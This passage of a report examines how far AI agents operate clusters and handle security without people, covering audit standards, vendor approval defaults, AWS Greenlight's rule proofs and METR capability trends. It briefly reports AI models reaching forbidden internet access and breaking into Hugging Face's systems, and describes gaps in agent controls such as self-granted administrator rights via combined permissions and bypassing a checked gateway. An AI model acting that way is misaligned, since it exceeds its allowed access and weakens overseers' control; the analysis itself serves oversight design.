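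Agents also prepare patches for security holes. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint with more than 250 people, which grew into a system that automatically investigates findings and sends tested patches to reviewers. This work prevents attacks more than it repairs their damage. In early July, before OpenAI understood what its models were doing, its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected server. OpenAI doesn't say how much of that cleanup agents did.

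### Whether triage is further automated

Agents make the first assessment of every security alert at Anthropic and almost every one at OpenAI. None of the access systems described here has comparable documented coverage. It is fairer to compare similar steps, though, because triage is an early step in security work, while granting access changes a live system.

| Step | Access | Security operations |
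|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Agents infer why someone needs data and draft requests | Agents investigate most or all alerts at some companies |
| Decide a small case | Agents approve data samples and single actions | Agents close emails they judge harmless |
| Change a live system | People approve lasting grants and active policies | Some containment is automatic, but people make the biggest decisions |

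By this comparison, agents still do more in security triage than in access provisioning, mainly in volume. The two fields differ less in the kinds of decisions agents may make. An agent that approves one query at Meta has about as much freedom as one that closes one email at Microsoft. Disabling an account during an attack also changes someone's access, so the security team may automate removals that the access team would send to a reviewer.

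### Which mistake is harder to notice and undo

Excessive access is easy to overlook because the person who receives it has no reason to complain, whereas someone who receives too little can't work and asks for help. Microsoft's phased rollout can detect a policy that is too strict by counting blocked sign-ins, but that count would not reveal one that is too lax.

A wrongly closed alert can also go unnoticed. Nobody reads the emails that Microsoft's agent closes, and analysts in its trial often accepted such verdicts even when they were wrong. People also miss warnings when no agent influences them. An OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access by a model in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not know how significant it was. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came on 19 July, after the models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

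Access grants are easier to check later than closed alerts, because each grant stays on a list with the date it was last used, while a closed alert is reviewed again only if the company arranges it. Anthropic has people review a sample of the code changes that agents approve, weighted towards the riskier ones. The same method would work for closed alerts.

The two mistakes also don't clearly differ in how reversible they are. An administrator can revoke a permission in seconds, and an analyst can reopen an alert just as fast, but neither can retrieve data that someone has already copied. In 2026, Meta employees were able to see sensitive user data after an engineer followed flawed advice from an AI agent, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta noticed that mistake, but unnoticed mistakes don't reach the news, so the example can't show how often wrong access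 goes undetected.

Microsoft's sign-in agent is the clearest evidence against the explanation that an agent's freedom depends on how easily its mistakes can be detected and reversed. Its most obvious mistakes are policies that block too many people, which are easy to detect and reverse, and software already does both. By that explanation, Microsoft could let the agent enforce new restrictions alone, but an administrator has to turn on each policy.

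The split between agents and people better fits how much depends on each decision. Agents decide alone about a single email, small data sample or command, while people decide about company-wide policies and permissions that may last for months. Time limits and budgets limit the harm from a wrong grant of access, even if nobody notices the mistake.

Delay is also more dangerous for alerts than for access requests. An attacker can continue while an alert waits, whereas leaving an applicant without access is inconvenient but usually safe. Google's M-Trends 2026 report, as SiliconANGLE summarises it, found that the time between a first intrusion and its handover to a second attacker had fallen from eight hours to 22 seconds in three years. When a security team can't read all its alerts, the alternative to an agent is no review at all, while a company that can't process all its access requests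 can make people wait. Audit requirements for a named approver probably slow the automation of access grants further.

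## Functions that still require a person, and why

People still do some jobs in cluster operations because agents do them badly, and others because they involve physical work, such as lifting a server out of a rack. An agent could probably do much of the rest, but an outside rule requires a person or the company prefers one. The reason matters because a better model wouldn't change an auditor's rule or replace a broken power supply.

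### What audit standards require

Customers rarely inspect a company's clusters themselves and instead rely on auditors, who check the company's procedures against a published standard. SOC 2 reports use criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for information security, PCI DSS covers companies that handle payment cards, and NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of controls for US federal systems.

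| Standard | Approval of changes | Separation of roles | Wording that implies people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The company must authorise, test and approve changes | The company must consider it when granting access | None |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Changes must follow a change management procedure | Conflicting duties must be separate | None |
| PCI DSS | Authorised parties must approve changes and document it | Roles in test and live systems must be separate | "Personnel" approve privileges |
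| NIST SP 800-53 | The organisation must review each change and approve or reject it | The organisation must separate the duties of individuals | "Individuals", and "personnel or roles" for new accounts |

None of the four explicitly requires a person to approve an ordinary change. A company could argue that a reviewing agent with its own identity and a record of its decisions meets the approval requirement. An auditor might well disagree, because the drafters assumed that approvers were people who could answer for their decisions. PCI DSS accepts automated code review, but if a company reviews code by hand, someone other than the author must do the review and management must approve the code.

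The standards are stricter about access. PCI DSS requires authorised personnel to approve privileges, and it uses "personnel" to mean employees, contractors and the like. This is the closest any of the four standards comes to explicitly requiring a person. Audit rules therefore give companies a firmer reason to keep people in charge of granting access than of merging code.

Separation of roles is harder to apply to agents. It is meant to prevent one person from committing fraud or making a careless change alone, since two people are unlikely to make the same mistake or conspire. Two agents that run on the same model may miss the same errors, even with separate accounts. They can also ask each other for help, as when Anthropic's production agent asked another Claude agent to push a fix. The standards don't say whether two such agents count as separate.

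### Laws, root keys and official statements

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. High-risk systems include safety components of critical digital infrastructure. The act's introductory text gives fire alarm controls in cloud data centres as an example and excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. An agent that rolls back a login service is therefore probably not high-risk. These obligations were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

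The clearest requirement for people concerns root keys. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites, derives its authority from a secret called a root key. Anyone who copied the key could impersonate any site that relies on it. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules, requires at least two people in trusted roles to act together, in a physically secure place, to store, back up or recover these keys. The rule covers only publicly trusted authorities. A company that uses a private root key inside its own cluster may choose its own procedure, though it has much the same reason for caution.

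European law also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach of personal data. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours. Both laws place the duty on the organisation and do not forbid an agent from drafting the notice. But NIS2 makes management responsible for overseeing security, and managers who can be held liable have good reason to read these notices.

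Claude's drafts of Anthropic's incident reviews are weakest on causes, which are what a regulator or an angry customer most wants to know. A wrong cause in an internal draft wastes an hour of someone's time, but in a public statement it may become evidence in a lawsuit. It is therefore sensible to keep a person involved in public statements, though doing so is mostly the company's choice.

### Default settings of three operations agents

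Vendors' manuals describe what an agent can do, but each customer decides what to switch on. In Azure SRE Agent, for example, the permission level determines which resources the agent can change, and the run mode determines whether it has to ask first. According to Microsoft, the agent can act only if both allow it.

By default, the agent has Reader permission, which lets it view but not change anything. Microsoft recommends the higher level, Privileged, only after a team trusts the agent's behaviour. A new agent also runs in Review mode by default, in which it proposes a change to Azure infrastructure and waits for a person to approve or refuse it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterwards. Microsoft suggests Review for live systems and Autonomous for test systems and recurring tasks that the team trusts.

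These defaults protect less than they seem to when the agent runs unattended. Teams set the run mode separately for each incident response plan and scheduled task, and in at least one version of the product, that mode is preset to Autonomous. An agent at Reader level would still have to stop, because it lacks permission to make the change.

An agent whose own identity lacks the necessary rights can, however, ask to use a person's rights for the action. Microsoft allows only someone with the agent's Administrator role to agree. In the invented login example, the agent would diagnose version 8.2 with read-only access, propose the rollback and carry it out with the engineer's rights, if she has that role. This is safer than giving the agent her standing permissions, as engineers did before the Kiro outage, but if she approves in a hurry, she could still give it more rights than the job needs.

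The agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool, from restarting an application to creating new resources. Microsoft says commands that only read data need no approval. For repeatable tasks, a team can approve a specialised sub-agent in advance and let it act automatically.

Only administrators can approve actions, and Microsoft enforces this on its servers even when the web portal shows other users the approval button. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* gives an example in which the agent drafts a repair and a manager approves it. But Microsoft also says that whoever creates an agent automatically becomes its administrator, so the same person can apparently set up the agent, choose its permissions and approve its actions. A company that needs separate roles for its auditors has to arrange them itself.

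Customers of AWS DevOps Agent decide how much it may read and whether it may change anything. AWS warns that an agent with too little access may miss a cause in the supporting infrastructure.

Another Microsoft agent has a much stricter limit. The Azure Copilot Observability Agent, which Microsoft made generally available in August 2026, investigates incidents but does not restart resources or change configurations. GeekWire reports that a new preview feature lets it start investigating alerts without a prompt, though people still choose and apply the fix.

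| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent | Azure Copilot Observability Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the product permits | Any operation in Azure's command-line tool | Operations on a supported list | None, as of August 2026 |
| Default access | Read-only | Changes switched off | Investigation only |
| Default approval | A person approves changes to infrastructure | A person approves every change | A person decides and makes the change |
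| Most the owner can switch on | Changes without approval | Changes after approval | Investigation without a prompt |

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent could already act without approval. GeekWire's description of an agent that acts by itself as still some way off therefore applies only to the Observability Agent, not to Microsoft's technology in general. Microsoft chose a stricter limit for that one product, perhaps because its customers mainly want help reading logs.

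Microsoft and AWS don't publish how many customers keep the default settings. Microsoft's figure of "up to 50%" of incidents resolved without a person suggests that some of its own teams have switched approval off, but it doesn't show what customers do. An administrator who is tired of approving actions during an outage can also easily change the default.

### Granting privileges and limiting the agents

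The best reason to have people set agents' permissions is that an agent could otherwise remove its own limits, and that reason holds however capable the agent is. In Microsoft Entra, an administrator has to grant the permissions that an agent uses on its own authority, and Microsoft blocks a set of high-risk permissions for agent identities. This block is stronger than a default setting because it doesn't depend on each customer's judgement.

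Setting Azure SRE Agent's connection to Google Cloud to "Write" gives the agent no additional permissions in Google Cloud, according to Microsoft. Someone with authority there has to grant them separately, so an administrator who misconfigures one system doesn't automatically give the agent access to the other.

Companies usually keep a few emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, that bypass the ordinary sign-in process when normal controls fail, and they lock away the passwords or security keys. If a faulty policy locks out every administrator, it also locks out an agent that signs in through the same system. The agent needs a working network and a working model too, so even a very capable one is a poor choice to hold emergency credentials if the outage can disable it. In addition, emergency accounts bypass the checks that make it reasonable to let an agent act at all.

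Stopping an agent only partly requires a person. Google requires both a stop button for engineers and automatic circuit breakers, which halt an agent that repeats an action too often or consumes too many resources. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also require that people or software be able to interrupt any agent action. Software is better at stopping a runaway loop because it reacts in milliseconds. A person is more useful for catching a plan that is wrong even though each action looks normal, and for deciding when it is safe to restart the agent.

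### Incidents that agents can't yet handle

At L3 on Google's scale, people still handle new kinds of incident that take several steps to resolve, mainly because agents aren't good enough at resolving them. Agents did badly on the self-sustaining failures in SREGym and on Anthropic's lost cache.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google disagree with Anthropic's Alex Palcuie about how to prepare people for these incidents. They call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially and want engineers to design the agents' limits instead. Palcuie fears that engineers who no longer handle small outages won't be ready for large ones. On Google's own scale, an L3 agent hands over exactly the incidents that need the most practice, which supports Palcuie. If an engineer used to handle 100 incidents a year and agents take the 90 easiest, she is left with ten hard ones and no easy ones to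 learn on. Simulated outages could replace some of the lost practice, but they include only faults that somebody has thought of.

According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent works at L2, where a person must approve critical actions, either because a safety check has failed or for a short time while people learn to trust it. A failed check means that the particular action may be dangerous. While engineers are still building trust, the action may be safe, and the company accepts the delay to collect evidence.

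People also decide what counts as evidence. Google sorts the past incidents it uses to test agents into bronze, silver and gold sets. Software labels the bronze cases using rules of thumb. Experts verify the gold cases, which Google then uses to calibrate the silver labels. If agents also produced the gold labels, a mistake they all shared would be scored as correct.

Merging changes still requires a person, partly because of the limits of AI and partly by choice. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have missed most of the bugs behind past incidents, which supports human review of risky changes, but people had missed those bugs too.

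### Hardware repair

Even when Borg has taken a broken machine out of service and software has identified the failed part, a technician has to walk to the rack and replace that part.

Robots do well where every part has the same shape and sits in a known place. For decades, tape libraries have used robotic arms to fetch cartridges, and a few operators have tried robots that swap disks. Server repairs vary much more. The technician may have to slide out a heavy machine, move cables from neighbouring machines, notice a bent pin and put everything back without disturbing a working system. Many data centres also contain several generations of equipment that wasn't designed for robots.

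Companies can reduce urgent repair trips without robots by keeping spare capacity and leaving failed machines in place until a technician can repair several in one visit. This doesn't help if the broken part is a cooling pump or a network switch that a thousand servers depend on.

### Ten functions and their reasons

| Function | Main reason for a person | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New incidents that take several steps | Agents do them badly | Papapanagiotou and colleagues; SREGym |
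| Approval of critical actions | Company's choice, sometimes after a failed safety check | Papapanagiotou and colleagues; Microsoft; AWS |
| Merging changes | Company's choice; auditors require approval but not explicitly by a person | Anthropic; SOC 2; ISO/IEC 27001 |
| Granting high privileges | A rule for card systems, company's or vendor's choice elsewhere | PCI DSS; Microsoft |
| Emergency access | Agents may fail in the same outage | Design of emergency accounts |
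| Control of root keys | A rule for public certificate authorities, company's choice elsewhere | CA/Browser Forum |
| Setting agents' permissions | Company's choice, to keep the other limits effective | Microsoft; Anthropic |
| Stop button | Company's choice; a rule for high-risk systems in the EU | Papapanagiotou and colleagues; AI Act |
| Hardware repair | Physical presence | Nature of the work |
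| Statements to customers and regulators | Company's choice, because it is liable for them | GDPR; NIS2 |

In this table, companies keep a person more often by choice than because agents can't do the work. The companies that choose to could let agents act alone now if they had enough confidence in the results, and AWS has begun to sell a product meant to provide that confidence.

### AWS Greenlight: a proof in place of an approval

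*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers who make agents wait for human review complain that the wait defeats the purpose of automation. Greenlight, which AWS released in preview in December 2026, lets them approve a set of rules once and then blocks any action that breaks one.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made the case for it with a calculation that Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, reports. An agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps has only "about a 35%" chance of getting through 1,000 steps correctly. The exact figure is nearer 37%:

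0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Real agents can often notice and correct mistakes, so the figure is probably too pessimistic. Garman's broader point is still sound, because even rare mistakes add up when an agent takes thousands of actions.

*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a service that, by default, blocks an agent from using any tool or reaching any network address. The team chooses which ones to allow, and a language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards, runbooks and records of past tool calls. Greenlight translates the rules into logic and checks them for conflicts and for routes to resources the agent shouldn't reach. It also lists the past calls that a new rule would have blocked. Once the team approves the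 rules, a gateway outside the agent checks every tool call against them.

The logical method is automated reasoning, which AWS has used for over a decade, for instance to check whether anyone on the internet can reach a customer's stored files. Take an invented rule that an agent may delete a server environment only if a check earlier in the same task found no customer traffic. A test would run the agent a few hundred times to see whether it obeys. Automated reasoning treats the possible sequences of calls as one logical problem and searches for any that breaks this condition:

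if step i is a deletion, then some earlier step j is a check that reported zero traffic

A proof that no permitted sequence of calls breaks the rule covers every such sequence, including those nobody thought to test. It therefore holds however the language model reasons, even if an attacker has tricked it.

In January 2026, the AWS engineer Marc Brooker argued for controls outside the agent. He called the right control a box, meaning a "strong, deterministic, exact" layer that limits which tools an agent can call and how (Brooker, 2026). AWS already had a product that did this (*Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents*, 2025). Google's gateway also applies fixed rules to its agents' requests.

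Greenlight's main addition is checking the rules themselves before they take effect. Frank Dickson, an analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), also credits it with rules that depend on earlier steps and with finding permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent with one permission to start programs and another to attach an administrator's role to them could give itself an administrator's powers.

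### What the proof leaves to the people who write the rules

The proof relies on assumptions that someone has to check, including that tools report accurate data. If the traffic monitor in the example is broken and reports zero, the agent may delete a busy environment without breaking the rule. A rule also covers only the spelling it was written for, so a ban on deleting anything labelled "production" would not protect an old database labelled "prod".

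The permissions analysis covers only the gateway and the software environment that the customer names. If the agent can reach the cluster through another gateway, or has an engineer's password, the proof does not cover what it does that way. Dickson notes that AWS discloses these limits in its documentation, and that some checks end without a definite answer.

No proof can establish that the rules are the right ones. If the traffic rule checks only the last ten minutes, the agent could delete a payroll system at three in the morning because nobody uses it until eight. The company would have an outage even though Greenlight enforced the rule correctly.

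Like Google's gateway, Greenlight can't tell whether an allowed action is a good idea. Microsoft acknowledges the same gap in its comparable toolkit for controlling agents. The toolkit's log can record that an action went ahead, but not whether it achieved its goal.

An AWS director described the benefit as "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement", according to Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. This applies to breaking rules, not to making mistakes. If half of the mistakes in Garman's example broke a rule, Greenlight would stop those, and the other half would still happen:

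0.9995^1000 ≈ 0.61

The agent would then have at most a 61% chance of finishing all 1,000 steps correctly, and less if a blocked action left it unable to continue. A company might still consider this a large improvement if the remaining mistakes did little damage.

A person who approves actions case by case can use knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why someone had closed the database that Microsoft's agent reopened in its demonstration. The Greenlight gateway could block the same action only if somebody had written a rule against it, though unlike a human approver, it doesn't get tired.

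People can approve rules as carelessly as they approve single actions. A language model may draft hundreds of rules from a company's runbooks, and a busy team may accept them after reading a few. Carelessly approving a rule has wider effects than carelessly approving one action, because it affects every later action the rule allows. The engineers who approve rules therefore need to understand the cluster at least as well as those who approved single changes.

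Some policies are too vague to become rules. The analyst Shashi Bellamkonda told CBINEWS that finance can set a maximum refund, but a person still has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. Similarly, an instruction to avoid risky changes during busy periods can't become a rule until somebody defines "risky" and "busy". Bellamkonda also asked what happens when an agent tries something no rule covers. Greenlight blocks tools that the team has not approved, but an agent could still use an approved tool in ways the team didn't foresee.

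Greenlight is too new for there to be evidence of its effect on outages, and many of the customers AWS names are still planning or testing its use. Dickson advises companies to run new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, to give each rule a named owner, and to keep a person involved in any action that can't be undone until the rules have proved reliable. For a cluster, that would mean letting an agent restart a program under a proven rule long before letting it delete a database under one.

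## How fast the set of human functions is shrinking

Dickson advises companies to let agents restart programs long before letting them delete databases. If they do, the functions that need a person will disappear one action at a time. Working out how fast this happens requires measuring the same thing at least twice. Researchers have repeatedly measured what models can do, and survey firms have repeatedly asked engineers about their work, but counts of what agents are allowed to do without a person are much rarer.

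Human work per incident can fall quickly while the number of functions reserved for people stays the same. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour on each incident and now spends three minutes reviewing and approving an agent's plan. Her work per incident has fallen by 95%, but someone still has to be on call at night because only a person may approve the plan. Letting the agent restart programs without approval may then save her only a few minutes a week, but it means nobody has to be on call for restarts.

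### METR's time horizons

The evaluator METR measures AI capability by how long tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks as fast as they can, has each model attempt the same tasks six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

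The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks and a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months. The two endpoints alone give a slightly slower rate:

log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 doublings

20 months ÷ 4.75 ≈ 4.2 months per doubling

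Both rates are faster than the 196 days that METR (2026) calculated for 2019 to 2025.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| March 2025 to November 2026, from the endpoints | 4.2 months | 7 times |
| Recent trend, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The endpoints come from different sets of tasks, because METR's older tasks were too short for the newest models. In May 2026, METR began warning that horizons above 16 hours on the older set were unreliable.

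Outside checks support the growth rate more than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

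Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. All the growth since March 2025 has been above 30 minutes, so easy doublings did not inflate it.

### What half the time means for a live system

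An agent that fails one of METR's tests loses a point, while an agent that fails on a live system may delete a database. In an invented example, an engineer needs five minutes to approve a rollback, and a wrong rollback adds four hours to an outage. If she would catch every wrong one, letting the agent act alone saves time only if its success rate *p* satisfies this condition:

5*p* > 240(1 − *p*)

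An agent has to be right more than 98% of the time before people can stop approving its rollbacks. If software can detect a wrong rollback and undo it within ten minutes, 67% is enough, so people could stop much sooner.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The shape of its curve allows a rough estimate:

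chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, *k* is about 0.86. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about eight minutes. Fithian found that length hardly matters in that range, so the true figure could easily be two minutes or thirty.

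METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would grow from eight minutes to three hours in about 16 months. Many incidents take an engineer less than three hours, so on this estimate agents could soon be reliable enough to handle them alone.

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check the answers. METR calls them "cleaner" than real work and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It compares the times humans took on its tasks to those of a new hire or a contractor who doesn't know the project. An on-call engineer knows her own systems and often relies on context that the agent lacks.

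Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In operations, people do similar work when they decide what counts as proof that an agent is safe to run unsupervised.

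### Repeated measurements on real work

OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete, without human intervention, the tasks its own researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

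These figures support a much slower rate than METR's. The failure rate on the shorter tasks fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, a relative drop of about 30%. If it kept falling by 30% every seven months, agents would need about six and a half years to reach 99% success. The estimate from METR's curve was 16 months for tasks of about the same length.

The pace for operations is probably between the two. Researchers tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, which hides some of the progress, though they may also have learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Like OpenAI's tasks, on-call work depends on context that nobody wrote down. But routine incidents repeat, so a team can test an agent on the same kind of fault hundreds of times, which is seldom possible in research.

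Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the sceptical case with a stricter threshold of 80% success. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at that threshold. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam compares benchmark and real-work figures for the same models.

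Naam acknowledges the objection that some tasks can't be completed. If one request in five is impossible, or the researcher drops it halfway, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, and an agent that makes any mistakes falls short of the threshold. The gap is still large enough that a company shouldn't base its agents' permissions on a benchmark horizon.

One of OpenAI's categories, checks on training runs, is close to cluster operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of these checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models for users. The 79% is a single measurement, so it doesn't show how fast the set of human functions is shrinking. The two results do suggest that agents are better at monitoring a cluster than at rewriting the software it runs.

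OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) has better evidence that the human workload is falling. Posts declined in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other staffed channel that had taken over the questions. Several support teams saw fewer people at their office hours, and one stopped holding them. But over six months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

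At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. The share can't keep growing at that pace, since two more doublings would take it past 100%. The figure comes from an index that gives more weight to tasks that take people longer and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy it.

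### What engineers report

For eight years, the monitoring software company Catchpoint has asked reliability engineers to estimate how much of their work is toil, meaning repetitive manual tasks that keep a service running without improving it. The median answer in its *SRE Report* (2026) is 34%, up from 20% a year earlier, or from 8 hours to nearly 14 in a 40-hour week.

Both samples are small. Catchpoint received 301 responses in July and August 2024 for the 2025 edition. Its parent company, LogicMonitor, reports 418 responses for the 2026 edition, collected in July and August 2025, 68% of them from North America. People probably give round numbers when they estimate their own toil, so the median can jump when a few answers change. The later survey closed before AWS launched its operations agent, so it doesn't cover the agents of 2026.

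When Catchpoint asked directly about AI's effect, 49% of respondents said it had reduced their toil, 35% saw no change and 16% saw an increase. Other causes, such as more releases or fewer colleagues, could explain why median toil still rose. Managers were more likely to see a reduction than the engineers who do the work. Catchpoint suggests that managers benefit from quicker summaries while engineers spend time checking the tools' output. Only 13% of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could monitor the reliability of AI components, and teams that can't monitor an agent have good reason to keep requiring human approval for its actions.

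*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) presents a survey of nearly 5,000 respondents by DORA, a Google research programme that studies how companies build and release software. The share of respondents who use AI at work rose from 76% in 2024 to 90% in 2025, according to TechTarget (2025).

DORA found in both 2024 and 2025 that teams that use more AI have less stable releases. Those teams also delivered software more slowly in 2024, but not in 2025. Harvey (2025) writes in *DORA 2025* that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability. Harvey told TechTarget that this was unsurprising because speed usually improves before stability. The survey shows a correlation and can't prove that AI caused the instability. But Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools, so it had little to gain from reporting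 the problem.

Neither toil nor adoption measures autonomy. An engineer who pastes an error message into a chatbot counts as an AI user, and so does one whose agent rolls back releases overnight. In a survey by Grafana Labs (2026), another monitoring company, 95% of respondents wanted AI to show its reasoning, and the most enthusiastic users insisted on this most. That comes slightly closer to measuring autonomy, but it is a preference, and engineers may want to see an agent's reasoning whether they approve its actions beforehand or read about them afterwards. To measure a change in autonomy, a survey firm would have to ask teams which actions their agents may take without approval, and repeat the question a year later.

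### Jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of network and computer systems administrators would fall by 4% between 2024 and 2034, while employment of information security analysts would grow by 29%. The projected fall is much slower than the growth in AI agents' time horizons, which increase tenfold in a year. But the bureau made these projections before most operations agents were on sale, and it relies heavily on past trends.

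Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported in February that US and British job statistics showed little effect from AI. It covered software jobs in general, and a change in a small occupation like reliability engineering could easily fail to show up in statistics that broad.

The causes of layoffs are hard to establish. Amazon's cut of about 30,000 corporate jobs is the largest at any of the companies discussed here, but it covered corporate jobs of every kind. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors after the first round in October 2025 that the reason was the company's culture, not money or, for now, AI. A chief executive may prefer that explanation, but a company that sells AI can also benefit from blaming layoffs on it.

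Evidence from the AI developers is mixed. Palcuie's reliability team at Anthropic was still hiring in March. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, The Rundown AI reports. The question was hypothetical and concerned research teams.

Even a clear fall in jobs would not prove that people had lost a function. If one engineer approves changes for ten services, a job that used to take ten engineers, nine jobs have gone but a person still approves the changes.

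### Whether human steps will disappear or multiply

On one view, companies drop approvals as agents prove reliable. Azure's network team provides the only repeated count of permissions in the evidence so far. Its agents could handle 12 categories of incident at first and 47 six months later, which is one doubling every three months:

log₂(47 ÷ 12) ≈ 2 doublings in 6 months

This is close to METR's recent rate, probably by coincidence. A team tends to start with the easiest categories, and it can split one category into several. The count also doesn't show how many incidents each category contains. Still, the count measures what agents are allowed to do without a person, which time horizons and surveys don't.

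The opposite view is that agents create new work for people because they increase the number of changes and sometimes cause outages. If the number of changes quadruples, as Google intends, and incidents grow in proportion, engineers have to spend 75% less time on each incident to keep their total workload constant. DORA's findings on instability support this view, as do the new approvals that companies introduce after something goes wrong.

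Companies have recently moved in both directions.

| When | Change | Human steps |
|---|---|---|
| After the December 2025 outage | AWS makes peer review mandatory for access to production | More |
| Between January and June 2026 | Microsoft's sign-in agent loses its default permission to create report-only policies | More |
| After the July 2026 incident | OpenAI expects staff to pause severe activity that they can't explain within 30 minutes | More |
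| August 2026 | AWS's operations agent may carry out changes that a person has approved | Fewer |
| December 2026 | AWS Greenlight lets a team approve rules once instead of each action | Fewer |

The table overrepresents new safeguards, because one added after a public failure gets more attention than an approval that a team quietly switches off. Many teams seem to have switched off approvals, since Microsoft reports that "up to 50%" of incidents are resolved without a person.

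Both views can be right about different functions. Teams will probably drop human approval first for frequent, reversible actions, such as restarts and rollbacks, because they can collect evidence quickly and a mistake does little harm. For these, a few years may be a cautious estimate. Rare, irreversible actions produce too little evidence to establish a 99% success rate. Even if an agent makes no mistakes in 20 deletions, its true failure rate could be above 10%. Better models alone won't remove the steps that auditors require or that exist to limit the agents.

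AI developers may soon publish more direct measurements of this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to track the share of work that AI leads and how well people can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do. It also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company to check its safety practices and report incidents.
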